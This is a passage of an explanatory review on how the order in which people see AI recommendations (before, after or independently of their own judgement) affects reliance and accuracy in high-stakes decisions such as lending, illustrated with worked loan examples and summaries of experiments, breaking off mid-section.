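# The order of human judgement and AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions

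## What the possible orders are and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model makes a recommendation about a case and a person makes the final decision. Banks use it for credit applications and hospitals use it for reading scans. It is also used in criminal justice, child welfare and hiring. The person can normally reject the recommendation, so the result depends on both the model's accuracy and how the person uses its output. That use depends partly on whether the person sees the recommendation before forming a view, after recording one, or never.

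A decision is high-stakes when an error can do serious and lasting harm to someone's health, livelihood or liberty, and a professional is accountable for it. Examples include granting a business loan, reading an X-ray and judging whether a defendant will reoffend.

### One loan application, four workflows

Suppose a baker asks a bank for €80,000 to open a second shop. The file holds three years of accounts, a credit history and a business plan, and the loan officer has visited the bakery. Left to herself, she would put the risk of default at 30%. The bank's AI system gives 60%. The bank declines any application above 50%, so the officer alone would approve the loan, while the AI recommendation is to decline it. (Real default risks and cut-offs are far lower; round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

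In an AI-first workflow, the officer can see the AI's 60% before she commits to any judgement. She reads the file with the AI output available and enters one decision. The bank's log records the recommendation and her final decision, but not the 30%, which she may have reached before looking at the AI output or may never have reached.

In a manual-first workflow, she reads the file, enters 30% and "approve", and only then sees the AI's 60%, after which she may revise. Her first entry is a provisional judgement, and the log records it with the AI recommendation and the final decision. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system and used it to study human advice long before they applied it to AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, follows the usual procedure. Participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, read the AI's prediction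 with an explanation, then predict and rate their confidence again.

In a mixed workflow, the order varies from one application to the next. The officer might have a button that reveals the AI output, which she can press before opening the file, after forming a view, or not at all. Or the system might offer advice on some applications and withhold it on others; *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses such strategies. The log needs time stamps because the design does not determine what the officer saw first.

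In an independent workflow, the officer and the AI system each assess the baker without access to the other's assessment, and a fixed rule combines the two. The baker gets the loan if the rule averages the assessments, which gives 45%, but not if it requires both to approve. Neither side revises its assessment, so the log contains only the two assessments and the combined result.

The AI-first workflow covers two displays that studies often treat as one. The 60% might appear as a red flag beside the baker's name in the officer's queue, so she knows the recommendation before she opens the accounts. It might instead appear next to the accounts, so she can read them before looking at the score. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines AI-first as giving the recommendation first and then letting the person accept or reject it. But the evidence it cites under that heading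 includes the radiology experiment from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which the "one-step" group saw the X-ray and the AI output at the same time.

Another borderline design makes the person wait 30 seconds for the recommendation. Le and colleagues classify it as human-first, their name for manual-first. The delay gives her time to read the case, but the design is AI-first if the test is whether she commits to a judgement before the AI output appears, because she does not. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, reports that the field has no common vocabulary for such protocols, so disagreements over labels are to be expected. For any study called AI-first, it is therefore worth checking how much of the case participants could examine before the recommendation appeared.

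### Over-reliance, under-reliance, override and switching

An override is a final decision that departs from the AI recommendation. If the AI recommends rejecting the baker's loan and the officer approves it, she has overridden the AI, regardless of what later happens to the bakery. Judging whether an override was good or bad requires knowing which answer was right. This is hard in lending because an applicant whom the bank rejects never gets the chance to repay or default.

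Where the right answer is known, over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. For an approve-or-decline decision with a provisional judgement on record, the possibilities are these:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's provisional judgement right | The two agree. The log gives no evidence of reliance. | The two disagree. Switching to the AI's answer is over-reliance; keeping her own is a correct override. |
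| Officer's provisional judgement wrong | The two disagree. Switching corrects her error; keeping her own answer is under-reliance. | The two agree on a wrong answer. If it stands, the final decision matches the AI, but she might have made the same mistake alone. |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out both cells in which the person and the AI initially agree. They argue that if the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can establish objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction.

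Researchers define over-reliance differently, especially for cases where the person's initial answer and the AI's recommendation are both wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and sorted them by the definition they used. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer that matches a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and counted only cases where the person initially disagreed with the recommendation. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which classifies outcomes by whether the AI's influence did good or harm. On that view, a person who gives up a wrong answer for a correct recommendation shows "beneficial over-reliance", which Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance. Over-reliance rates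 from different papers may therefore measure different things.

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write it as a conditional probability, Pr(final = AI | AI ≠ human), which is undefined for cases where the two agree. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) splits the disagreements by whether the AI was correct. Within these groups, over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people switched to, and under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that they did not switch to.

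For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the initial gap:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the officer starts at 30%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 40%, the weight is (40 − 30) / (60 − 30), or one third. A weight of zero means she did not move, and a weight of one means she adopted the AI's figure. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice, and a weight above one means she overshot it. When her first estimate equals the AI's, the formula divides by zero, and when the two are close, a one-point shift produces a large weight.

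The weight of advice and the switch rate can differ for the same decision. At 40% the baker is still under the bank's cut-off, so the officer approves the loan and her decision does not count as a switch. The weight of advice is still above zero, because she moved her estimate towards the advice. If she had moved to 55%, the weight would have been five sixths and the baker would have lost the loan. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both measures are descriptive. They show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should have relied on it.

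### Agreement is not accuracy

In a hypothetical example, two officers, Anna and Ben, each decide the same 100 applications manual-first. Each is right on 70 before seeing the AI output, and the AI is right on 80. The officer and the AI are both right on 60 applications and both wrong on 10. Only the officer is right on another 10, and only the AI is right on the remaining 20. Each officer therefore disagrees with the AI on 30 applications. Each switches to the AI's answer on 15 of these and never changes an answer that the AI confirms. Anna switches only where the AI is right. Ben switches on all 10 applications where only he was right, and on just 5 of the 20 where only the AI was right.

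| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Final decisions that match the AI | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Over-reliance, among disagreements | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Under-reliance, among disagreements | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 85 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

A bank that monitored only agreement and switching would see no difference between Anna and Ben, although Ben does worse with the AI than he did without it. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports accuracy on the cases that began with a disagreement, alongside the agreement and switch fractions. Anna would score 25 out of 30 on that measure, and Ben would score 5.

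Guo and colleagues also divide the shortfall by its source. They compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer with the better expected result. If we assume, generously, that she could tell who was right in every disagreement, she would get 90 applications right, or 85 if limited to 15 switches. Anna's shortfall of 5 decisions is therefore all reliance loss, because she followed the AI too seldom. Ben has the same reliance loss and another 20 decisions of what they call discrimination loss, because he followed the AI on the wrong applications. They express both losses relative to the most that combining the two answers could add to the better of them alone, which in this example is 10 decisions (90 against the AI's 80). The two losses need different remedies, so telling Ben to trust the AI more, or less, would not address most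 of his problem.

The same paper objects to judging reliance case by case with hindsight. In the example, the AI is right in two disagreements out of three. An officer who knows that figure, and cannot tell from the file which recommendations are good, does best to switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagree. She will get 80 applications right, but the usual definition will count 10 of her decisions as over-reliance even though she used her information as well as anyone could. The usual definition also treats a near-even call and an obvious one alike. Both criticisms are fair, but case-by-case rates are still the field's common measure, and they are informative if the over-reliance and under-reliance rates are read together.

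### The measurement problem

We have figures for Anna and Ben only because each recorded a provisional judgement, and manual-first is the only one of the four workflows that asks for one. The independent workflow also records an unaided human answer, but the person never reconsiders it. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without a provisional judgement, we cannot trace how the person would have decided without the advice. Researchers have mostly responded by building manual-first experiments. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis count, 20 used a sequential procedure and 4 used a concurrent one, with some using both.

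An AI-first workflow still allows a coarser classification. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts each trial by whether the participant adhered to the advice or overrode it, and by whether the advice was correct. If the officer declines the baker's loan after seeing the 60%, that counts as adherence, but we can't tell from the log whether the AI output changed her mind or she would have declined anyway.

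Making a provisional judgement can itself change the final decision, so how often people revise in a manual-first workflow can't be taken as a measure of AI's influence on decisions generally. An officer who has entered 30% may hold on to it because it is already hers, a form of anchoring, the pull of whichever assessment came first. Or having to enter a number may have made her read the accounts more closely. Either way, her final 40% doesn't show what she would have entered had she seen the AI output from the start. A low switch rate among manual-first officers could mean that the workflow protects good judgement or that it hardens bad judgement, and the AI-first workflow produces no switch rate for comparison.

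Measuring the effect of order therefore requires comparing randomly assigned groups. A bank could randomly assign half its officers to AI-first and half to manual-first, give everyone the same applications, and compare the groups on correct final decisions, time taken, and the share of recommendations followed, counted separately for right and wrong recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues divided their radiologists into separate groups in this way. Having each officer work both ways requires fewer officers, but habits carry over, so an officer who records provisional judgements in the morning may still form them silently in the afternoon.

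Adding a group of officers who work without AI makes the results easier to interpret. If AI-first officers make more errors than unaided officers on applications where the recommendation is wrong, researchers can use the difference to estimate how many errors the AI caused, without recording provisional judgements. Results from mixed workflows need more caution, because officers who choose when to consult the AI probably do so on harder applications. Simply comparing consulted and unconsulted cases would then confuse the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the case.

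Even a well-run randomised comparison measures the combined effect of several changes. Manual-first changes when the AI output appears, and it also adds a data entry and a second look at the file. Separating the effect of the timing from that of the added steps would take one more group, whose members record a judgement and then reconsider it without any AI output.

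## Why the order could change a decision

For someone who weighed evidence perfectly, it would make no difference whether the AI recommendation came before or after her own reading of the file. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. It works with odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% risk of default corresponds to odds of 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which for a loan is how many times more common the evidence is among borrowers who default than among those who repay. If the officer's evidence and the AI's are independent given the outcome, then:

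posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of own evidence × likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence

Suppose a florist applies for a loan at the same bank as the baker. One in five comparable borrowers defaults, so the prior odds of default are 0.25. On a visit, the officer finds the florist vague about her suppliers, which is twice as common among borrowers who later default as among those who repay. This is soft information, qualitative knowledge that is hard to put into a model. The AI system flags the application as high-risk, and it flags defaulters at four times the rate of borrowers who repay. If the officer starts with the visit, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.5 and then, with the flag, to 2. If she starts with the flag, they go from 0.25 to 1 and then, with the visit, to 2. Either way, odds of 2 mean a 67% risk of default, and the bank turns the florist down because it declines anything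 above 50%.

An order effect must therefore come from outside the formula. The officer might give too little weight to whatever comes later, or what she sees first might change how closely she reads the rest. Weights are easiest to express in log-odds, where the logarithms of the likelihood ratios are added. If she gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, she halves the logarithm of 4, which reduces the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2. The odds are then 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1, a risk of 50%. This is no longer above the cut-off, so the florist gets her loan.

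Half weight is a moderate assumption. Yaniv and Choshen‐Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who in 1968 had people revise a hypothesis as they sampled evidence. Participants needed two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should have. Needing two corresponds to half weight, and needing five would leave the florist's risk at about 40%.

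### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the visit and the flag are independent given the outcome. Suppose a run of late payments in the credit history worried the officer, and the AI system used the same history. Its ratio of 4 already includes the late payments. The correct odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, and an officer who also multiplies by her own 2 counts the late payments twice and declines a loan she should have granted. The base rate can also be counted twice. If the AI reports a 50% risk instead of a flag, that figure already includes the one-in-five default rate, and the officer has to divide the AI's odds by the prior odds to recover the ratio of 4.

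*Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (2006) recommends a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which the person relies completely on the model for the information that went into it and concentrates on what the model lacks. For the florist, the officer would leave the credit history to the AI and add only her findings from the visit. A manual-first workflow makes this harder, because a single provisional figure mixes what she read in the accounts with what she learned in the shop.

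Overlap can also make people overconfident. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 article on mental shortcuts, Tversky and Kahneman observe that people trust a prediction more when its inputs agree. But inputs often agree because they are redundant, and independent inputs of the same quality would allow a more accurate prediction. An officer who learns that the AI agrees with her may feel surer than she should if both views rest on the same accounts.

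The order can create overlap where there was none. If the flag colours how the officer interprets the florist's vagueness, the visit is no longer independent evidence. The officer's view can also influence the advice, at least when the adviser is human. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) show in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* that people who reveal their own view when asking for advice benefit less from averaging the two opinions, because the opinions then share errors. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), they argue that thinking independently beforehand makes people more likely to reveal that view. The officer's view can't affect a credit score computed from the file, but it might affect a chatbot's answer if she types her provisional judgement into the question.

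### Each workflow has its own anchor

Anchoring is the best-known reason to expect an order effect. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

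People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. In another demonstration, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explain that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result.

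The officer may therefore start from the AI's estimate of 60% for the baker in an AI-first workflow, and from her own 30% in a manual-first workflow. Suppose the evidence warrants 45%, but she adjusts only halfway towards that figure. She ends at 52.5% in the AI-first workflow and declines the loan, or at 37.5% in the manual-first workflow and approves it. Recording a provisional judgement replaces the AI's anchor with her own, which helps only if hers is closer to the truth. The independent workflow avoids both anchors because a rule combines the two estimates.

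Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, the AI's 60% carries information, so Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling every move towards AI advice a bias. In the experiments he discusses, the researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate when its real accuracy on the test cases was around 60%, and he argues that people who believed them were reasonable to follow it. He adds that a person who defers to the AI unless she sees a clear reason not to can produce the same data as one who adjusts too little from its answer. This is a good objection to treating agreement with the AI as evidence of anchoring. It has less force when the order changes people's answers, because two equally able officers who have absorbed the same file and the same recommendation should reach the same answer, whichever they saw first.

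The theory that people stop adjusting too early is in doubt. If it were right, hurrying people should leave them closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier could not confirm this effect in four studies with 898 participants. So a bank can't assume that giving officers more time per application would reduce the influence of the AI's figure.

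*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders directly, using human advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes the procedure. In one online survey, 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph. Half received advice before seeing the photograph, and half made their own guess before receiving advice. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, but the researchers presented it as one other person's answer. People who got the advice first trusted it less and made fewer final guesses close to it. A further experiment with 1,232 people included some deliberately extreme advice, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw extreme advice first stayed too close to it. Those who guessed first were more accurate overall, though people in both groups were more accurate than they would have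 been without advice.

Advice-first participants moved too far from good advice and not far enough from bad advice. Both results could come from starting at the advice and shifting some way off it, regardless of its quality. In an AI-first workflow, this habit would lead to under-reliance on good recommendations and over-reliance on bad ones. The effect may be weaker in a bank, however, because an officer who knows the AI's track record has more to go on than these participants did.

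### Discounting other people's advice

Researchers usually trace the judge-advisor system to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the early work, and Kämmer's *Behavioral and organizational research on advice-based decision making* covers 143 empirical studies from 2006 to 2020. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) draws two lessons for AI from this research. People can partly judge the quality of advice, since they use good advice more than bad. But they also overweight their own opinions and heavily discount advice that is far from them. A manual-first officer would then be least receptive to the AI's recommendation when it differs most from her own judgement, which is when it could change her decision.

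Yaniv and Choshen‐Hillel tested whether people would use advice better if they had no opinion of their own. Their participants estimated the calories in various foods. In the first experiment, one group recorded an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates, while the other group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter. The table gives the average error in calories.

| Experiment | Knew the food from the start | Saw advice without knowing the food |
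|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 (recorded an estimate, then saw advice) | 66.0 |
| 2 | 76.0 (saw food and advice together) | 66.1 |
| 3 | 78.2 (saw food and advice together) | 66.2 (after learning the food and revising) |

In every experiment, people who saw the advice without knowing the food made more accurate estimates, although they felt less confident than the others until they learned what the food was. In the first experiment, people who recorded an estimate before seeing the advice left it unchanged 52.5% of the time. Yet their own estimates were no more accurate than a randomly chosen adviser's, and a simple average of all six figures would have reduced the error to about 55.

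In the left-hand column, the errors in the first two experiments are almost identical (76.2 and 76.0), even though one had people record an estimate first, which is manual-first, and the other showed them the food and the advice together, which is AI-first in the broad sense. The groups came from different experiments, so the comparison is loose. Yaniv and Choshen‐Hillel conclude that people form an opinion silently as soon as they know what they are judging. If so, an officer who sees the AI's score next to the baker's accounts may discount it as much as one who makes a provisional judgement first. The red flag in the queue could have a different effect, because the officer sees it before the accounts.

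These results favour advice first, whereas Rader and colleagues found that guessing first was more accurate. The quality of the advice probably explains much of the conflict. The calorie participants had several advisers, each about as good as the participant, so giving the advice almost any extra weight improved their estimates. The age experiment had one adviser, and some of its advice was deliberately bad. In the third experiment, the calorie participants also had to commit to an estimate based on advice alone before they learned what the food was, and few banks would ask a loan officer to decide in a similar way.

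### Commitment, effort and the search for evidence

Yaniv and Choshen‐Hillel argue that people discount advice mainly because they know the reasons for their own view but not for an adviser's different one. This would affect a bare credit score more than most advice. The researchers doubt that commitment to an earlier answer explains their results, because their participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy. But they accept that commitment can be powerful when an opinion is public or when changing it threatens someone's self-image. A loan officer's provisional judgement, stored under her name where a manager can read it, is closer to those conditions.

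Fogliato and colleagues cite further reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including sunk costs (the reluctance to abandon something one has already invested in) and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs). They also cite work by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing had improved the outcome. All of these effects would lead to under-reliance in a manual-first workflow. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, could operate in either order. A manual-first officer might reread the accounts for reasons to keep her 30%, and an AI-first officer might read them for reasons to believe the 60%.

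Saving effort can also lead to errors in either order. An AI-first officer can save time by reading less of the file once the AI's answer is on the screen. A manual-first officer has to do some reading, but she can save effort afterward by ignoring the AI, because revising her answer would mean reopening an analysis she had finished. Fogliato and colleagues compare reopening it to returning to a task after an interruption. For the florist, whose two pieces of evidence are independent, these failures would have the following effects.

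| What goes wrong | Workflow where it is likelier | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither | 67% |
| Own evidence gets half its weight | AI-first | 59% |
| Own evidence goes unread | AI-first | 50% |
| AI's evidence gets half its weight | Manual-first | 50% |
| AI's evidence gets no weight | Manual-first | 33% |

The manual-first errors are larger here only because the AI has the stronger evidence. If the visit had a ratio of 4 and the flag had a ratio of 2, the AI-first errors would be larger.

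Some evidence suggests that people use advice to become more accurate rather than to save effort. In *No decision‐maker is an Island*, Schrah, Dalal and Sniezek (2006) let participants consult an expert while they gathered information. Everyone did so, but typically only after completing more than 75% of their own search. Those participants chose when to ask, as in a mixed workflow. An AI-first display takes that choice away, so its users may not be as diligent.

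The same experiment suggests that advice changes what people look for. Participants searched to generate hypotheses before taking advice, and to test them afterwards. A loan officer who sees the AI's answer first might therefore begin by testing it and never look at anything unrelated to it, such as the florist's suppliers. Rader and colleagues report a more encouraging result in one of their studies, where people who received advice first were more likely to look for additional cues. We can't tell from theory alone whether an early recommendation would make an officer search more or less.

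### When each order should win

Most of these mechanisms predict that people will follow the AI more in an AI-first workflow, for better and for worse. If the officer's unaided judgement would be equally good in both workflows, and she never changes an answer that the AI confirms, the effect on accuracy is:

gain from AI-first = (share of cases where only the AI is right × fall in under-reliance) − (share where only the officer is right × rise in over-reliance)

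In the earlier example of 100 applications, the officer is right on 70 and the AI on 80. The AI alone is right on 20 and the officer alone on 10. Suppose she can't tell good recommendations from bad, and follows half of the ones she disagrees with in a manual-first workflow and 80% in an AI-first workflow. She then gets 75 applications right manual-first and 78 AI-first. When she follows right and wrong recommendations equally often, the gain is the increase in the share she follows multiplied by the difference in accuracy, here 0.3 × (80 − 70) = 3. If the AI were less accurate than her by the same margin, she would get 3 fewer applications right AI-first than manual-first.

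Now suppose that forming her own view first helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Working manual-first, she follows 80% of the right ones and only 20% of the wrong ones, and gets 84 applications right. That is 6 more than with AI-first, even though the AI is still more accurate than she is. In this example, AI-first does better only if it raises over-reliance by less than two percentage points for every point it takes off under-reliance.

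Manual-first should work better if the officer is more accurate than the AI, or if she can recognise its mistakes and the workflow helps her do so. AI-first should work better if the AI is clearly more accurate and she is poor at spotting its errors, but then the bank should ask what her review adds. Collins thinks people more often depart from good advice too much than too little. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts, and found that one group's changes increased the error while another's had no net effect.

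Making people follow an AI less often does not by itself make them more selective about when to follow it. Lu and colleagues had 428 people judge whether film reviews were positive, and showed some of them another person's opinion alongside the AI recommendation. Those people followed wrong recommendations less often, but they also rejected correct ones more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI recommendation could easily have the same result.

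The calculation leaves out how much effort the officer puts into reading the file. If she sees the AI's recommendation first and then skims the file, her own judgement gets worse and she is less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

### The comparison with forensic science

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure for a similar problem, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and documents its features before she sees the suspect's print. She may revise her notes afterwards, but the procedure limits such changes and requires her to record them. This reduces the risk that seeing a feature in the suspect's clean print will lead her to "find" it in a smudged mark. She should not be told facts that have no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession.

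The case for having loan officers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation applies in much the same way wherever the material is ambiguous. An officer has to decide whether a business plan is credible or a florist's vagueness is suspicious, and may interpret either less favourably after seeing a 60% risk estimate.

The analogy fails because the later information serves a different purpose in each case. The examiner needs the suspect's print to make the comparison, whereas an AI recommendation already answers the loan officer's question. The recommendation is more like a colleague's verdict, and a laboratory that wants an independent check doesn't show the first examiner's verdict to the second. The equivalent in lending is the independent workflow.

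The examiner also contributes one piece of evidence to a case that a court will decide. If a confession influences her finding and the jury then hears about the confession separately, the jury counts it twice. Her independence is therefore valuable even if the confession would have made her more accurate. The loan officer, however, combines the evidence and makes the decision herself. If the AI has information that she lacks, a procedure that limits how far she may revise her judgement would make her rely on the AI too little.

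## Experiments with lay participants

Most experiments on order use members of the public, recruited through websites that pay small sums for short tasks. Researchers can cheaply assign hundreds of these people to different workflows at random, using cases whose outcomes are already known. But the participants have no training in the decision, and a mistake costs them a small bonus at most.

### Predicting risk before seeing the AI's estimate

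Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran an early, large comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In it, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant awaiting trial would miss a court date or be arrested again, and 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person read 40 short profiles and chose a risk in steps of 10%. Bonuses depended on the Brier score, here 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Answering 50% every time would score 0.75.

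One group of participants saw the AI's estimate next to the profile, which is AI-first in the broad sense, and another worked manual-first. Of the four other groups, one had no AI, one found the AI's estimate already filled in on the form, one received an explanation with the estimate, and one learned the true outcome after each prediction.

The manual-first group made the best predictions in both settings, but only by a small margin. In the pretrial setting, participants averaged 0.768 across all conditions and the AI averaged 0.803, so even copying the AI every time would have added only 0.035. No group judged the AI's accuracy well or followed it more when it was more reliable.

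The gap may also have been small because people can choose their own order when everything is on the screen at once. When Green and Chen asked participants how they had used the AI, some said they had started from its estimate and adjusted it. Others said they had tried not to look at it until they had reached a conclusion. Participants who did this with the ordinary display were already working much like the manual-first group.

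Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) gave laypeople a similar task in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis via Crowdsourcing Studies* and found no detectable effect from asking for a prediction first. The order therefore seems to matter little for risk predictions based on a few lines of text.

### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive answer and makes the person think. In medicine, examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps for AI advice with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified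 the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and named the one with the next most.

| Design | What the participant does | Workflow | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Makes a choice, sees the AI's suggestion and explanation, and may change the choice | Manual-first | A second decision |
| Wait | Sees a message that the AI is processing the image, then its suggestion | AI-first, with time to think | 30 seconds |
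| Ask for the AI | Clicks a button to see the suggestion, or never sees it | Mixed | One click |

Buçinca and colleagues expected each design to motivate people differently. People who had answered first were expected to be curious about why the AI disagreed, those who had to wait to form a hypothesis in the meantime and check it against the AI's explanation, and those who had asked for advice to take more interest in it. The wait is long for a task like this, since a session of 26 meals took 15 minutes on average.

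The comparison groups either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The row for correct suggestions is a rough estimate from the two rows above it, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
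| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly helped people resist bad suggestions, although they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. It did not make them more accurate overall. Based on the calculated row, this seems to be because they also rejected more good suggestions, as Lu and colleagues' participants did.

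The 48% pools the three forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. Their experiment is therefore evidence for slowing people down in some way, but a bank can't tell from it whether recording a provisional judgement works better than a delay or a button. The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to catch because the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph, whereas a loan officer has no such clue that a default estimate is wrong.

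People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate display (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptance. The correlation could also arise because participants who noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less.

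Forcing interventions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

### Judgement first against advice first

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, isolated the effect of order more cleanly, because both of their groups did the same two steps. In one step, participants judged a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low with no AI on the screen. In the other, they saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it. The manual-first group did the steps in that order, and the AI-first group did them in reverse.

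The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain. Each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. The fictitious AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The table shows how many participants gave the answer the witnesses supported in the third case.

| | Manual-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
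| Judgement with no AI on the screen | 66.2% (before seeing the AI) | 36.8% (after seeing the AI) |
| Response with the AI on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment with people who had, so the nearly twofold difference in accuracy measures the harm done by bad advice. The effect of order shows up in the final decisions, which were right 43.2% of the time manual-first and 36.8% of the time AI-first. With the AI on the screen, the difference between 43.2% and 34.2% was not statistically significant, although a real gap of nine points could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

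The manual-first group did well at first but lost much of its advantage when the AI's wrong assessment appeared. Only 10 of 74 people in the manual-first group and 15 of 76 in the AI-first group adopted that assessment. Most of the others who answered incorrectly must have chosen "medium", the only remaining answer. The AI's error left them unsure but did not persuade them, so counting only the people who switched to the AI's answer would miss most of the harm.

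A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases and only witness statements that pointed clearly one way. The AI assessment was wrong in three of the cases. With that assessment on the screen, 31.3% of the manual-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group got all three right. Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people state their own judgement first, but acknowledge that this did not protect the final decision from the AI's errors. They suggest that the AI should only offer a second opinion on human judgements, and that another person should settle any disagreements.

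In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 853 people answered questions and could say that they did not know. The researchers decided who received AI advice. When no money was at stake, people without advice said they did not know 35% of the time, and people with advice did so 1% of the time. Paying for accuracy raised the rate among people with advice to only 7%, though it also made them more likely to override the AI. In another experiment, participants could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it much less often when money was at stake.

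In Agudo and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants became less certain after seeing the AI's answer. The results probably differ because those participants had strong evidence against the answer, whereas someone who would otherwise say "I don't know" has little evidence of any kind. A recommendation can therefore weaken well-founded confidence as well as create false certainty. In a bank, the false certainty could do harm on applications that an officer would otherwise have referred to a colleague.

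### Advice on only some cases

If bad advice does harm even after a person has made a judgement, one solution is to show advice only when it is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each predicted the risk posed by 50 defendants. After making each prediction, participants saw the AI's prediction only if a second model estimated that it would improve on their own.

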